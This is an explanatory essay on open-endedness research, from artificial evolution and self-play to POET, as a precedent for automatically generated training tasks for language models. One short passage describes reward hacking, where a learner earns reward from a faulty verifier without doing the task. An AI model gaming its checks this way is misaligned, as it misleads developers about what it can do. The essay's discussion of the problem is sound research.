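# Open-endedness research as a precedent for automatically generated training tasks

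## What it would mean for generated tasks to sustain progress

Open-endedness research, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), studies processes that keep producing new and learnable things with no fixed end point. Biological evolution is the usual example. Jiang (2023) adds human technology and culture in the doctoral thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, and notes that no artificial system had yet sustained such a process. Since about 2019, researchers in the field have built systems in which one program invents training tasks and another learns from them. In many designs, the tasks change as the learner improves. The researchers hoped that the two programs would keep improving for as long as they ran.

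Most of the early work used mazes, obstacle courses and video games, and had little to do with the large language models behind chatbots. The two lines of work now overlap. Developers train language models on large sets of tasks that a computer can mark, but the models exhaust these tasks, and writing more by hand takes time and money. Generating tasks automatically is an obvious solution, and the older systems are the closest thing to a record of how well it works.

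### Learning from scored attempts

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm adjusts the learner so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. The algorithm searches for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The *environment* is the program that presents the situation, responds to actions and returns the reward. A *task* is a situation plus a rule for scoring what the learner does in it, such as a game level, a maths problem or a coding exercise.

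For a language model, the situation is a written prompt. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the model attempts the task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In one of their examples, the model works on a software repository with a bug in it, and the grader runs a suite of tests to see whether they now pass. The *verifier* is the mechanism that decides whether an answer is right, and it can be a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge.

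Several common training algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same task. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for tasks marked simply right or wrong. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and its *advantage* is rᵢ minus the group's average reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three succeed. The average is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure one of −0.375, and the update shifts the model towards the successful answers. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model has used computing time on eight answers without learning from them. With a success rate of p, the average squared advantage is p(1−p), a quantity called learnability that later work uses to choose tasks. The same holds more loosely outside language models. *General Intelligence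 Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) observes that a learner gains nothing more from a fixed challenge it can already meet, and that a challenge far beyond its abilities seldom produces an informative experience.

Whether a task counts as "never solved" depends on how many attempts the model gets and how long its answers can be. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time, but 128 in a row only about 8% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When Lu, Kumar and colleagues raised the answer limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) on a set of maths problems with most of the easy ones removed, the share that the model never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

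Finer scoring can also help. When the verifier's marks supply no signal, the method in *VeriGate* (2026) scores the individual steps of a solution, which made the share of prompts without any reward fall faster. On an especially hard subset, though, the reward for correct final answers stayed close to zero. Difficulty therefore depends on the learner, the budget and the scoring as well as on the task, and a task that is too hard today may become solvable after more training. Mastered tasks rarely become useful again. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

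### Why language models run short of tasks

The present wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1, a model trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. A model eventually stops improving on a fixed collection of such problems. *RLVE* (2025) describes a small open model whose performance had levelled off after training on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 hours of processor time. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) tested that model on the same collection and found that only about a quarter of the problems still produced a mixture of successes and failures. They also applied the training recipe to a stronger model, which stalled or got worse after about 300 training steps, while the weaker one had improved for over two thousand. Two models are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect, since a more capable learner has less to gain from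 the same problems.

Developers can buy more tasks, but tasks are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible for complex software work. According to press reports in September 2025, Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Interviewees also said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, and they named maintaining quality at scale as the main bottleneck. Training on a poor task wastes money too, since by one company's estimate a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task.

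### Generators, task spaces and curricula

A *task generator* is anything that produces new tasks automatically, such as a random sampler, an evolutionary search, a trained network or a language model. Its *task space* is the set of all tasks it could produce. For example, if a program draws mazes from two settings, grid size and number of walls, its task space contains every maze within the limits of those settings, possibly an astronomical number, but no maze with a locked door, because nobody wrote doors into the program. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about simulators in general, that one with adjustable settings can span a vast space of tasks and still offer only the kinds of experience its designers built it to simulate.

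The simplest way to use a generator is to draw tasks at random, without regard to the learner. This is *domain randomisation*, the standard baseline. Jiang says it is often a strong baseline, but points out that as the task space grows, random draws may rarely or never produce useful tasks.

An *automatic curriculum* is a rule that chooses or creates the next training tasks according to what the learner can do now. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as prioritizing tasks at the frontier of the learner's abilities, neither too hard nor too easy. The idea of ordering tasks is much older than the automatic version. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, trace it to a 1985 experiment in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, first with long, light poles and then with shorter, heavier ones.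 The experimenters fixed that order themselves, whereas in an automatic curriculum a function takes the history of the learner's attempts and returns the next task. Designers want the function that gives the best performance on a separate collection of target tasks after a set number of training steps. The function may vary the starting position, goal, reward, surroundings or opponent.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) states that a curriculum's quality depends on the quality of the tasks available to it, so a good selection rule cannot make up for a poor set of tasks. Jiang and colleagues distinguish *prioritised training*, which picks the most informative items from existing data, from *active collection*, which gathers more data. Prioritised training changes when and how often a learner meets each task, but not the range of possible tasks. According to Jiang,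 a curriculum can keep presenting tasks at the learner's frontier until none remain, or indefinitely if the space contains unlimited complexity. It is therefore important to be able to tell a space of unlimited complexity from one that is merely large.

### A million problems and one skill

A generator can produce many new tasks without sustaining progress, so counting them is not enough. Suppose a generator fills in the template "a times b" with whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a thousand choices for each number, so the template yields a million problems, all solvable and easy to check. A learner that has picked up long multiplication from the first ten thousand will also get the other 990,000 right. The learner has never seen those problems, yet they produce no update, for the reason given above. The learner's ability to generalise, which the training was meant to produce, has made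 the remaining problems useless for further training.

An arithmetic generator can produce an unlimited number of problems by using longer numbers. Pairs of six-digit numbers alone give about a trillion. Problems with longer numbers may be somewhat harder, since they have more steps where an error can occur, and a learner could gain some accuracy from them. But it will not learn from them how to set up an equation or find a bug in a program.

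A supply of tasks is *bounded* here if a limited set of skills is enough to solve every task the generator can make. The multiplication template is bounded even if the numbers can be any length. A bounded supply can still be large, and one that covers enough skills could outlast any training budget a developer can afford. But it eventually runs out of new skills to teach, and adding more examples of the same kind does not delay that.

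Real generators are often more like the template than you would expect from the number of tasks they produce. Lu, Kumar and colleagues write that hand-engineered generators often vary a problem's surface details but keep the same reasoning structure. Lu, Acuna and colleagues note that a single hand-built environment can supply endless examples with adjustable difficulty, but that people have found it hard to build more than a few hundred distinct environments because each needs manual design.

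Collections that weren't made from a template can also contain few problems that are useful for training a given model. Lu, Kumar and colleagues pooled about 78,000 maths problems from four open sources and had one model, gpt-oss-120b, attempt each problem eight times. It had a mix of successes and failures on only 12.2% of the problems, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and succeeded every time on the rest. They then trained the model on a sample of 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and separately on only the 862 problems in that sample with mixed results. Training on the 862 produced the better model. Those 862 problems would not be the same set for a different model, since changing the model moved about a third of the harder problems from one category to another.

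So a useful new task has to demand something new of the learner, and it has to be solvable, checkable and not yet mastered. Jiang and colleagues give a similar list: the learner must have room to improve and be able to do so efficiently, and the tasks' solutions must not conflict. A maze generator would break the last rule if the same symbol marked the exit in one maze and a trap in the next.

Any one of these conditions is easy to meet on its own. Adding random clutter makes a maze unlike any earlier one, and repeating old tasks guarantees that they have solutions. Meeting the conditions together is harder at the edge of what the learner can do. If the learner never passes a task, the task may be hard or impossible, and Barber and Denain report that developers may need a person to solve it independently to find out. Checking answers also tends to get harder as the tasks do, except in areas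 such as formal proof, where a program can check an answer that it could not have found.

### Three questions for every system

The systems built since 2019 differ widely in their tasks and learners, but the same three questions apply to all of them.

1. Do new solvable tasks keep appearing?
2. Does ability keep rising on held-out tasks that the generator did not make?
3. When progress ended, what ended it: the task space, the verifier, the learner, the compute budget, or only the end of the experiment?

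By itself, a long list of generated tasks is weak evidence on the first question, as the multiplication template illustrates. There also has to be some sign that the later tasks require abilities that the earlier ones did not.

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that experimenters keep out of training and use only to measure ability. Their source matters, because a learner trained on the multiplication template will score close to 100% on multiplication problems it has never seen, and that score will show nothing about its general mathematical ability. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's overview of recent work on language models, distinguishes the score on generated tasks, which it warns is easy to inflate, from transfer to a benchmark that people assembled and the model never trained on. With mazes, an experimenter can test on layouts larger or denser than any in the training space,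 which is a fairer test but still measures only ability at mazes.

The cause of a plateau is harder to establish, because a flat curve looks much the same whatever the cause. Experimenters can find out by changing one thing at a time. If the same learner starts improving again on tasks from another source, the old task space was the limit. If a larger learner gets further with the same generator, the original learner was the limit. Without such a comparison, they have to judge from indirect signs.

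A faulty verifier is especially easy to miss, since the training score may keep rising while the learner finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this problem, *reward hacking*, as their chief concern about quality. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that a verifier that runs code or checks a formal proof stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model's answers become, whereas rewards derived from the model's own outputs are limited by the model's existing knowledge. A grader for essays or business plans may become less reliable as the answers grow more sophisticated.

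What a precedent implies for language models depends mostly on why its progress stopped. If a walking robot stopped improving because its designers had described terrain with a handful of numbers, the result is evidence against small task spaces, but weak evidence about a generator that can write any program. A small network that could hold no more skills is likewise weak evidence about a model many thousands of times larger. A verifier that failed as tasks grew harder is a more serious precedent, because language models face the same problem wherever no program can check the answer. If computing power ran out first, one needs to know how fast the computation required for each further gain was rising, since extra computing power helps little when that requirement climbs steeply. If the experimenters stopped while ability was still rising, the run gives only a minimum for how long progress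 can last.

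## Artificial evolution, self-play and generated game levels before 2020

Attempts to build a process that keeps producing new things began decades before 2019, in a field called *artificial life*, whose researchers try to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. In two of its best-known software experiments, Tierra and Avida, small programs copy themselves with errors and evolve by natural selection, without a neural network or training algorithm. Tierra also has no hand-written tasks, because the challenges each program faces come mostly from the other programs around it.

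### Tierra and Avida

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which could only find its own beginning and end, reserve a free block of memory and copy itself there. The operating system gives every program short turns on the processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, it also deletes programs, starting with those that are oldest or have made the most errors. Bits flip at random, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Tierra has no scoring rule, so programs leave more descendants simply by copying themselves quickly or avoiding deletion. Ray thought that any simulation with a fitness function fixed in advance was a dead end.

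Parasites usually emerged in Tierra within the first few million instructions executed. For example, one flipped bit in instruction 42 makes a program misidentify where it ends, so it copies only its first 45 instructions, omitting the copying routine. The short offspring cannot reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra may run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring runs a neighbour's copying routine and competes with its host for space. Resistant hosts evolved, then parasites that got round the resistance, then *hyper-parasites* that take over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. Ray called this open-ended evolution. He argued that since this kind of machine code can express any computation, it should be able to evolve to any level of complexity.

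Later measurements did not support this. Standish writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity at first and then "peter out". To find out whether Tierra's programs were becoming more complex or only longer, Standish measured how much of each program affected its behaviour. Let ω(s, x) be the number of programs up to length s that behave exactly as program x does, and let N be the number of possible instructions. The complexity of x is the limit of s·log₂N − log₂ω(s, x) as s grows. Padding a program with instructions that any others could replace without changing its behaviour does not increase its complexity.

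Over a run of six billion instructions, program length rose from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but complexity did not rise. Ray's original program had a complexity equivalent to about 70 instructions, compared with about 34 for a 397-instruction program that appeared in the second half of the run. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that complexity might take much longer to accumulate.

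The usual explanation is that the programs soon exhaust a simple environment. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* reports that after the first parasites appeared in a Tierra run, most innovations drove earlier types extinct and few opened up unused resources. Tierra's language could express any program, but its world rewarded programs only for copying themselves and fending off their neighbours. The same problem can arise with any generator that can write arbitrary code, because the system may reward only a small part of what the generator could produce.

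Avida, which Adami, Ofria and Brown created in 1993, did offer other rewards. Its programs earn extra processor time, and so reproduce faster, by performing computations such as adding two numbers (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) found that it kept a more diverse population than Tierra, which tended to stabilize early. A graded series of rewards also produced more complex programs. In an experiment by Lenski and colleagues, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, the hardest of nine rewarded logic functions, which checks whether two inputs are equal. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) recount in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* that EQU appeared only when simpler functions were rewarded too. But the experimenters wrote the list of rewarded functions,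 and a population that masters all nine has nothing more to gain from it.

### How to tell whether novelty continues

It is hard to judge by eye whether a simulated world has stopped producing anything new. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test based on survival. The experimenter chooses which *components* to track, for instance distinct genomes. Each component i has an activity aᵢ(t), which is its age. Diversity, D(t), is the number of components that exist at time t, and mean activity is the sum of all the aᵢ(t) divided by D(t). *New activity* is the sum of the activities of only those components that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, also divided by D(t).

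Bedau and colleagues ran a control, which they called a neutral shadow, to decide how long a component must last to count as a probable adaptation. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death in the real run but picks at random which individual reproduces or dies, so fitness doesn't affect survival. A component that lasts longer in the real run than chance would explain is probably an adaptation.

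A system then falls into one of three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity or unbounded activity. In an unbounded system, diversity keeps growing and new activity stays above zero. The fossil record since the Cambrian period, which comprises 7,111 families of organisms in one data set, was classified as unbounded. Bedau and colleagues also tested Echo, John Holland's artificial ecosystem in which agents fight, trade and mate. They varied its mutation rate, interaction rate and resource tax across their whole workable range, and diversity always levelled off. They suspected that no artificial system then in existence was unbounded.

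Maley soon built a trivial one that did. Its "parasites" are strings of 32 bits that spread across a grid of fixed "hosts", and a parasite does better the more of its bits match its host's. Diversity and activity rose until Maley stopped the run with half the grid full, although this result depends on extrapolating one curve past that of its neutral shadow. Maley thought nobody would accept the model as open-ended, because its niches came from outside and its products would never surprise anyone.

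Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* uses a stricter version of the test. It repeatedly resets the shadow to match the real population, and subtracts from each component's activity whatever it would have gained by chance. Stout and Spector tried to fool this version in 2005 with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. The only self-contained artificial world to have passed it is Channon's own Geb, in which evolving neural networks control the agents. Geb's maximum complexity kept rising as Channon enlarged the world and the networks, but only with the logarithm of their size. If that trend held, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce individuals with about 53 active genes, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000. So Geb may never reach a plateau, but each further gain requires vastly more computing than the last. Observers also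 struggle to see what its agents are doing after the early stages, so the statistics are the main evidence.

Researchers disagree about what such tests should measure. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) list four families of definition: continuing novelty, unbounded evolution, continuing growth in complexity, and a defining feature of life. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) made the ongoing generation of "interesting" new entities one of their categories, but reached no consensus on the best way to categorise the field. They conceded that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but kept the word because some systems, such as one by Hintze, endlessly generate different entities that are statistically much the same. The multiplication template also generates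 an endless supply of different but statistically similar arithmetic problems.

Adams and colleagues point out that a finite deterministic system with no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A row of w two-state cells does so within 2ʷ steps. This limit cannot be what stopped Tierra, because its memory holds 300,000 bits and, even without random mutations, it could run for longer than the age of the universe before it had to repeat.

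Bedau and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their activity statistics. Someone must decide beforehand what the components are, so the test may not directly register a new kind of thing. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents living in a shared world, makes the same criticism of most definitions of open-endedness. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, add that the statistics ignore new functions that components acquire, and that some measures in a rival toolkit, MODES, make sense only in Avida. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, still regard the test by Bedau and colleagues as the best available, though few people use it. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, note that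 the field has no agreed standard measure.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a definition closer to the concerns of people who train models. It ties open-endedness to whether continued improvement requires the learner to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. Neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough to meet this definition, and the multiplication template would not meet it either.

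In practice, most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). Tierra produced variation through random bit flips, but a language model can now write the new programs instead. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) applied this method to Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer that can run any computation. Even so, the programs tended to converge on a single general-purpose behaviour.

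### Opponents that improve

Avida also provided an unusually clean test of whether an improving opponent makes a good curriculum. Zaman and colleagues removed the extra reward for harder functions and added parasites, which could infect a host only if they shared at least one function with it. Hosts therefore did best with functions that few parasites had. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

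Hosts ended up less complex when the experimenters froze the mix of parasites halfway through, or replayed its changes from an earlier run, than when the parasites evolved in response to the hosts. It also mattered that individual parasites often kept four or five functions, because a host could then seldom escape by going back to one it had used before. In a version that kept only one new host or parasite at each step, the hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

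*Self-play* applies the same idea to a learning program, which trains by playing against copies of itself. In a symmetrical game without draws, the learner beats its copy half the time, the success rate at which learnability, p(1−p), is highest. As the learner improves, its opponent does too, so it meets harder positions without anyone designing them. However, an even score does not prove progress. Two rock-paper-scissors players who each adapt to the other's latest habit can repeat the same cycle of strategies forever. Many self-play systems therefore keep some older opponents, which serve the same purpose as the parasites' memory.

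The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore continuations and choose a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network's estimates to better match the search's choices and the actual result of the game. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. It later beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6.

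Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games. Self-play provides a very good curriculum within chess, because it supplies a practically unlimited number of positions and the rules verify every result perfectly. But the board, the legal moves and the winning condition never change, so a better opponent can only make the chess problems harder. Most of the gain in chess strength came early in the run, and the later hours added little. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned its own model of how a game works and could also play 57 Atari video games, but it too was trained separately for each one.

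*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) used the opponent to set tasks. An agent has two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either return the environment to its starting state or, if the experimenters can reset it, start from the beginning and reach the state where Alice stopped. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Bob's reward is −c·t_B and Alice's is c·max(0, t_B − t_A), where c is a scaling constant. Alice therefore gets the most reward for tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob. Once Bob can do a task in no more steps than she took, she gets no reward for it and has to find another. Bob's task is solvable because Alice has just done it herself or, in an environment where actions can be undone, has done its reverse. The method therefore doesn't need a way to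 tell hard tasks from impossible ones.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues mixed this game with ordinary training on a target task. In several environments, including a grid world and a small part of the game StarCraft, Bob then needed fewer attempts at the target task to learn it. The experiments measured learning speed and did not test how long Alice could keep inventing tasks. When neural networks controlled the agents, Alice's tasks were usually too narrow, even when the training rewarded her for varied behaviour. In 2021, OpenAI extended the method to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around on a table and Bob learned to reproduce her arrangements, after which he could handle goals he had never trained on, such as stacking blocks. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in a similar way, with one role writing problems and the other solving them.

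Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a more ambitious scheme in *PowerPlay*, which appeared as a report in 2011. PowerPlay searches jointly for a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver passes both that task and every earlier one. It starts with the pairs that are quickest to find and check. Making an old solution faster or shorter also counts as a new task.

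If the search always succeeds, the procedure keeps producing new solvable tasks and the solver never forgets how to solve earlier ones. But the rule does not require new tasks to be useful. A solver can satisfy it by memorising one more arbitrary string that its predecessor could not reproduce. Checking also takes more computation as the list of earlier tasks grows, although Schmidhuber suggested rechecking only those that a change could affect. In 2012 Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber ran the first experiments, with small neural networks on simple problems. The results showed that the procedure works at that scale, but not that it leads to anything like general ability. The procedure's central test, that the old solver must fail where the new one succeeds, is now much easier to apply because language models can write both tasks and checking programs.

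### Generated game levels

Video-game developers have long used programs to make levels so that players could enjoy a game many times. Reinforcement-learning researchers adopted this practice, called *procedural content generation*, because an agent trained on one level tends to memorize it and fail when the layout changes.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) adjusted the difficulty of generated levels to the agent's performance. Their generators, for four simple arcade-style games, took a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Training began at 0, and each win raised the setting by 0.01 while each loss lowered it by the same amount. This rule settles at a success rate of one half, where wins and losses balance, so it keeps the learner near maximum learnability without calculating it. In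 some games, agents trained this way did better with less data than agents trained on levels of fixed or random difficulty. Results on levels designed by people varied and depended heavily on how the generator was built. The curriculum also stops getting harder once an agent wins at difficulty 1.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and tested how many levels an agent needs before it stops memorising them. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels drawn from the full generator. Agents trained on small sets scored far better on levels they had seen than on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, a larger set eventually improved even the score on the training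 levels, although it might be expected to be harder to learn. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a varied set of levels itself acts as a curriculum.

The figure of 10,000 levels is a useful estimate of how much variety a learner needs to learn one simple game properly. It provides little evidence about sustained progress, because the test levels came from the same generators as the training levels. Later methods that choose levels by how much the learner can gain from them have beaten random selection on Procgen, but they still choose from the same 16 games.

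### Two long runs at OpenAI

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to control a real five-fingered hand. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the network learned to hold the cube and turn them. A simulator never matches reality exactly, so the team varied its settings, such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts with a single value for each setting. From time to time, the system sets one of them to the edge of its current range and measures the network's performance. It widens the range slightly if average performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one.

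The final network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. On the real hand, it completed six of ten attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns, and two of ten at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. It also coped with disturbances that the simulator had never included, such as a rubber glove on the hand. Results on the real robot had kept improving with longer training over wider ranges, with no clear plateau. But staff had also improved the simulator, the algorithm and the network along the way, so it is hard to say how far the automatic curriculum would have got alone. The hand became more reliable under stranger conditions, but its only task was still to manipulate a cube. In 2022 a team at the chip company Nvidia used a version of the method to teach another robot hand to rotate a cube, with far less computing power.

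New kinds of behaviour were easier to see in OpenAI's other experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps, and could move objects and lock them in place. The hiders had some time to prepare at the start of each game. They scored when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored when at least one could, but neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

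At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the barricade and climb over. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after about 380 million games in all, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" on it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. By about 460 million games, the hiders had learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

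The long gap before box surfing shows how hard it is to identify a plateau. Someone who stopped the run at 300 million games, after almost 200 million without a new strategy, would have wrongly concluded that no more would appear. The researchers reported no further strategy after the hiders began locking the boxes. By then the seekers had little left to use, although a longer run might have produced another late discovery. The skills transferred only partly: agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three of five separate tests of abilities such as memory and construction.

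In hide-and-seek, the layout of the rooms varied, but the objects, physics and scoring stayed the same, and the pressure to invent new strategies came entirely from the other team. In POET, which researchers at Uber published the same year, that pressure came from the terrain instead.

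## POET and the invention of obstacle courses, 2019 to 2020

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) is an algorithm that designs obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. A team at Uber published it in 2019 and an enhanced version in 2020. The original eventually stopped adding new courses that its walkers could learn to cross, but the enhanced version was still adding them when the experiment ended. Comparing the two gives unusually direct evidence about why this kind of system stops producing new, learnable tasks.

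### From solvable mazes to learnable courses

POET builds on *minimal criterion coevolution*, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017. In their experiment, a population of mazes evolved alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. A maze could reproduce, with small random changes, only if at least one network could solve it, and a network could reproduce only if it could solve at least one maze. In a single run, the mazes became more complex and the networks kept evolving to solve them.

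*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which Stanley also worked on, describes two weaknesses in the earlier method. The method doesn't reward a network for getting better at a maze it has already solved. It also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with practice, so the mazes get harder only by random drift. POET trains a learner on every task, and it accepts a task that no learner can solve yet if one has made a promising start on it.

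### How POET works

The walker has two legs with four motorised joints. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units each controls it. The network's 24 inputs include joint positions and the distance to the ground ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. To solve a course, the walker must reach the far end with a score of at least 230, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

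POET describes each course with eight numbers: the minimum and maximum stump height, gap width and step height, plus the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. In the main experiments, it held up to 20 courses at a time, each paired with its own walker.

At regular intervals, POET selects the courses whose walkers score 200 or more, which usually means the walker can reach the end. It copies these courses with slight changes to some of their numbers, such as moving a limit on gap width by 0.4, until it has 512 candidates. Each candidate inherits its parent's walker, and POET discards the candidate unless that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. These limits are meant to exclude courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from. Because success requires a score of only 230, a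 course can pass this test even if its walker already completes it.

POET ranks the remaining candidates by novelty, the average distance between a candidate's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present. Starting with the most novel, it tries every current walker on each candidate, pairs the candidate with the best walker and applies the 50-to-300 rule again. It adds a limited number of courses each time and retires the oldest when it runs out of room.

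Meanwhile, every walker trains on its own course. In each training step, POET makes 512 copies of the walker's network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all on the course. It then shifts the original weights towards those of the copies that did well. The change is (α/nσ) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, where θ is the weights, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, σ is the size of the noise, E is the score, n is the number of copies and α sets how far the weights move. An *iteration* consists of one training step for every walker, plus any new courses and transfers that are due.

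In a *transfer*, POET tests each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates outscores the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker. Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 replacement attempts, and roughly half succeeded.

### The walker that learned to stand

One lineage shows why transfers matter. On the first course, which was flat, a walker learned to shuffle forward on bent legs. This gait worked well enough there, and small changes did not improve it. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and transferred a copy of the walker to it. The copy often tripped at first, but after several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

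At iteration 1,175, a copy of the standing walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. It kept improving, and after the same amount of training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching gait. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfers switched off, and its gait did not change in any important way.

An ordinary curriculum would have moved the walker from flat ground to stumps and never returned it to flat ground. Wang and colleagues call a course like the one with small stumps a *stepping stone* because practising on it produces a skill that turns out to be useful elsewhere. They argue that designers can't predict which tasks will be stepping stones, so an algorithm should keep many kinds of task and regularly test whether skills carry over between them.

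### The controls, and the choice of targets

To find out whether the invented courses were necessary, Wang and colleagues tried to solve some of POET's courses without POET. They first trained walkers from scratch on courses with only one type of obstacle, using the same training method and making five attempts at each course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, all far below 230. The walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

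A more demanding comparison used a curriculum that led directly to the target. The walker began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, some of the obstacle settings moved one step closer to their final values. Wang and colleagues set thresholds for gap width, stump height and roughness, and called a target "challenging" if it passed one, "very challenging" if it passed two and "extremely challenging" if it passed all three. Walkers trained with the curriculum often solved the challenging courses but fell short on the harder ones. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. However, POET had also been training walkers on other courses at the same time, so it used more training steps in total.

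Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without transfers. These runs did not produce a single solved course in the extremely challenging category.

The comparisons with direct training and with the curriculum used only courses that POET had already solved, which could favor POET. Suppose two equally good methods can each solve a random tenth of all hard courses. If you test the second method only on courses the first has solved, it will solve a tenth of them, while the first will have solved them all. Choosing courses from the second method's successes would reverse the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm without a preset goal requires some analysis after the fact, and that POET can't guarantee a solution to any particular course.

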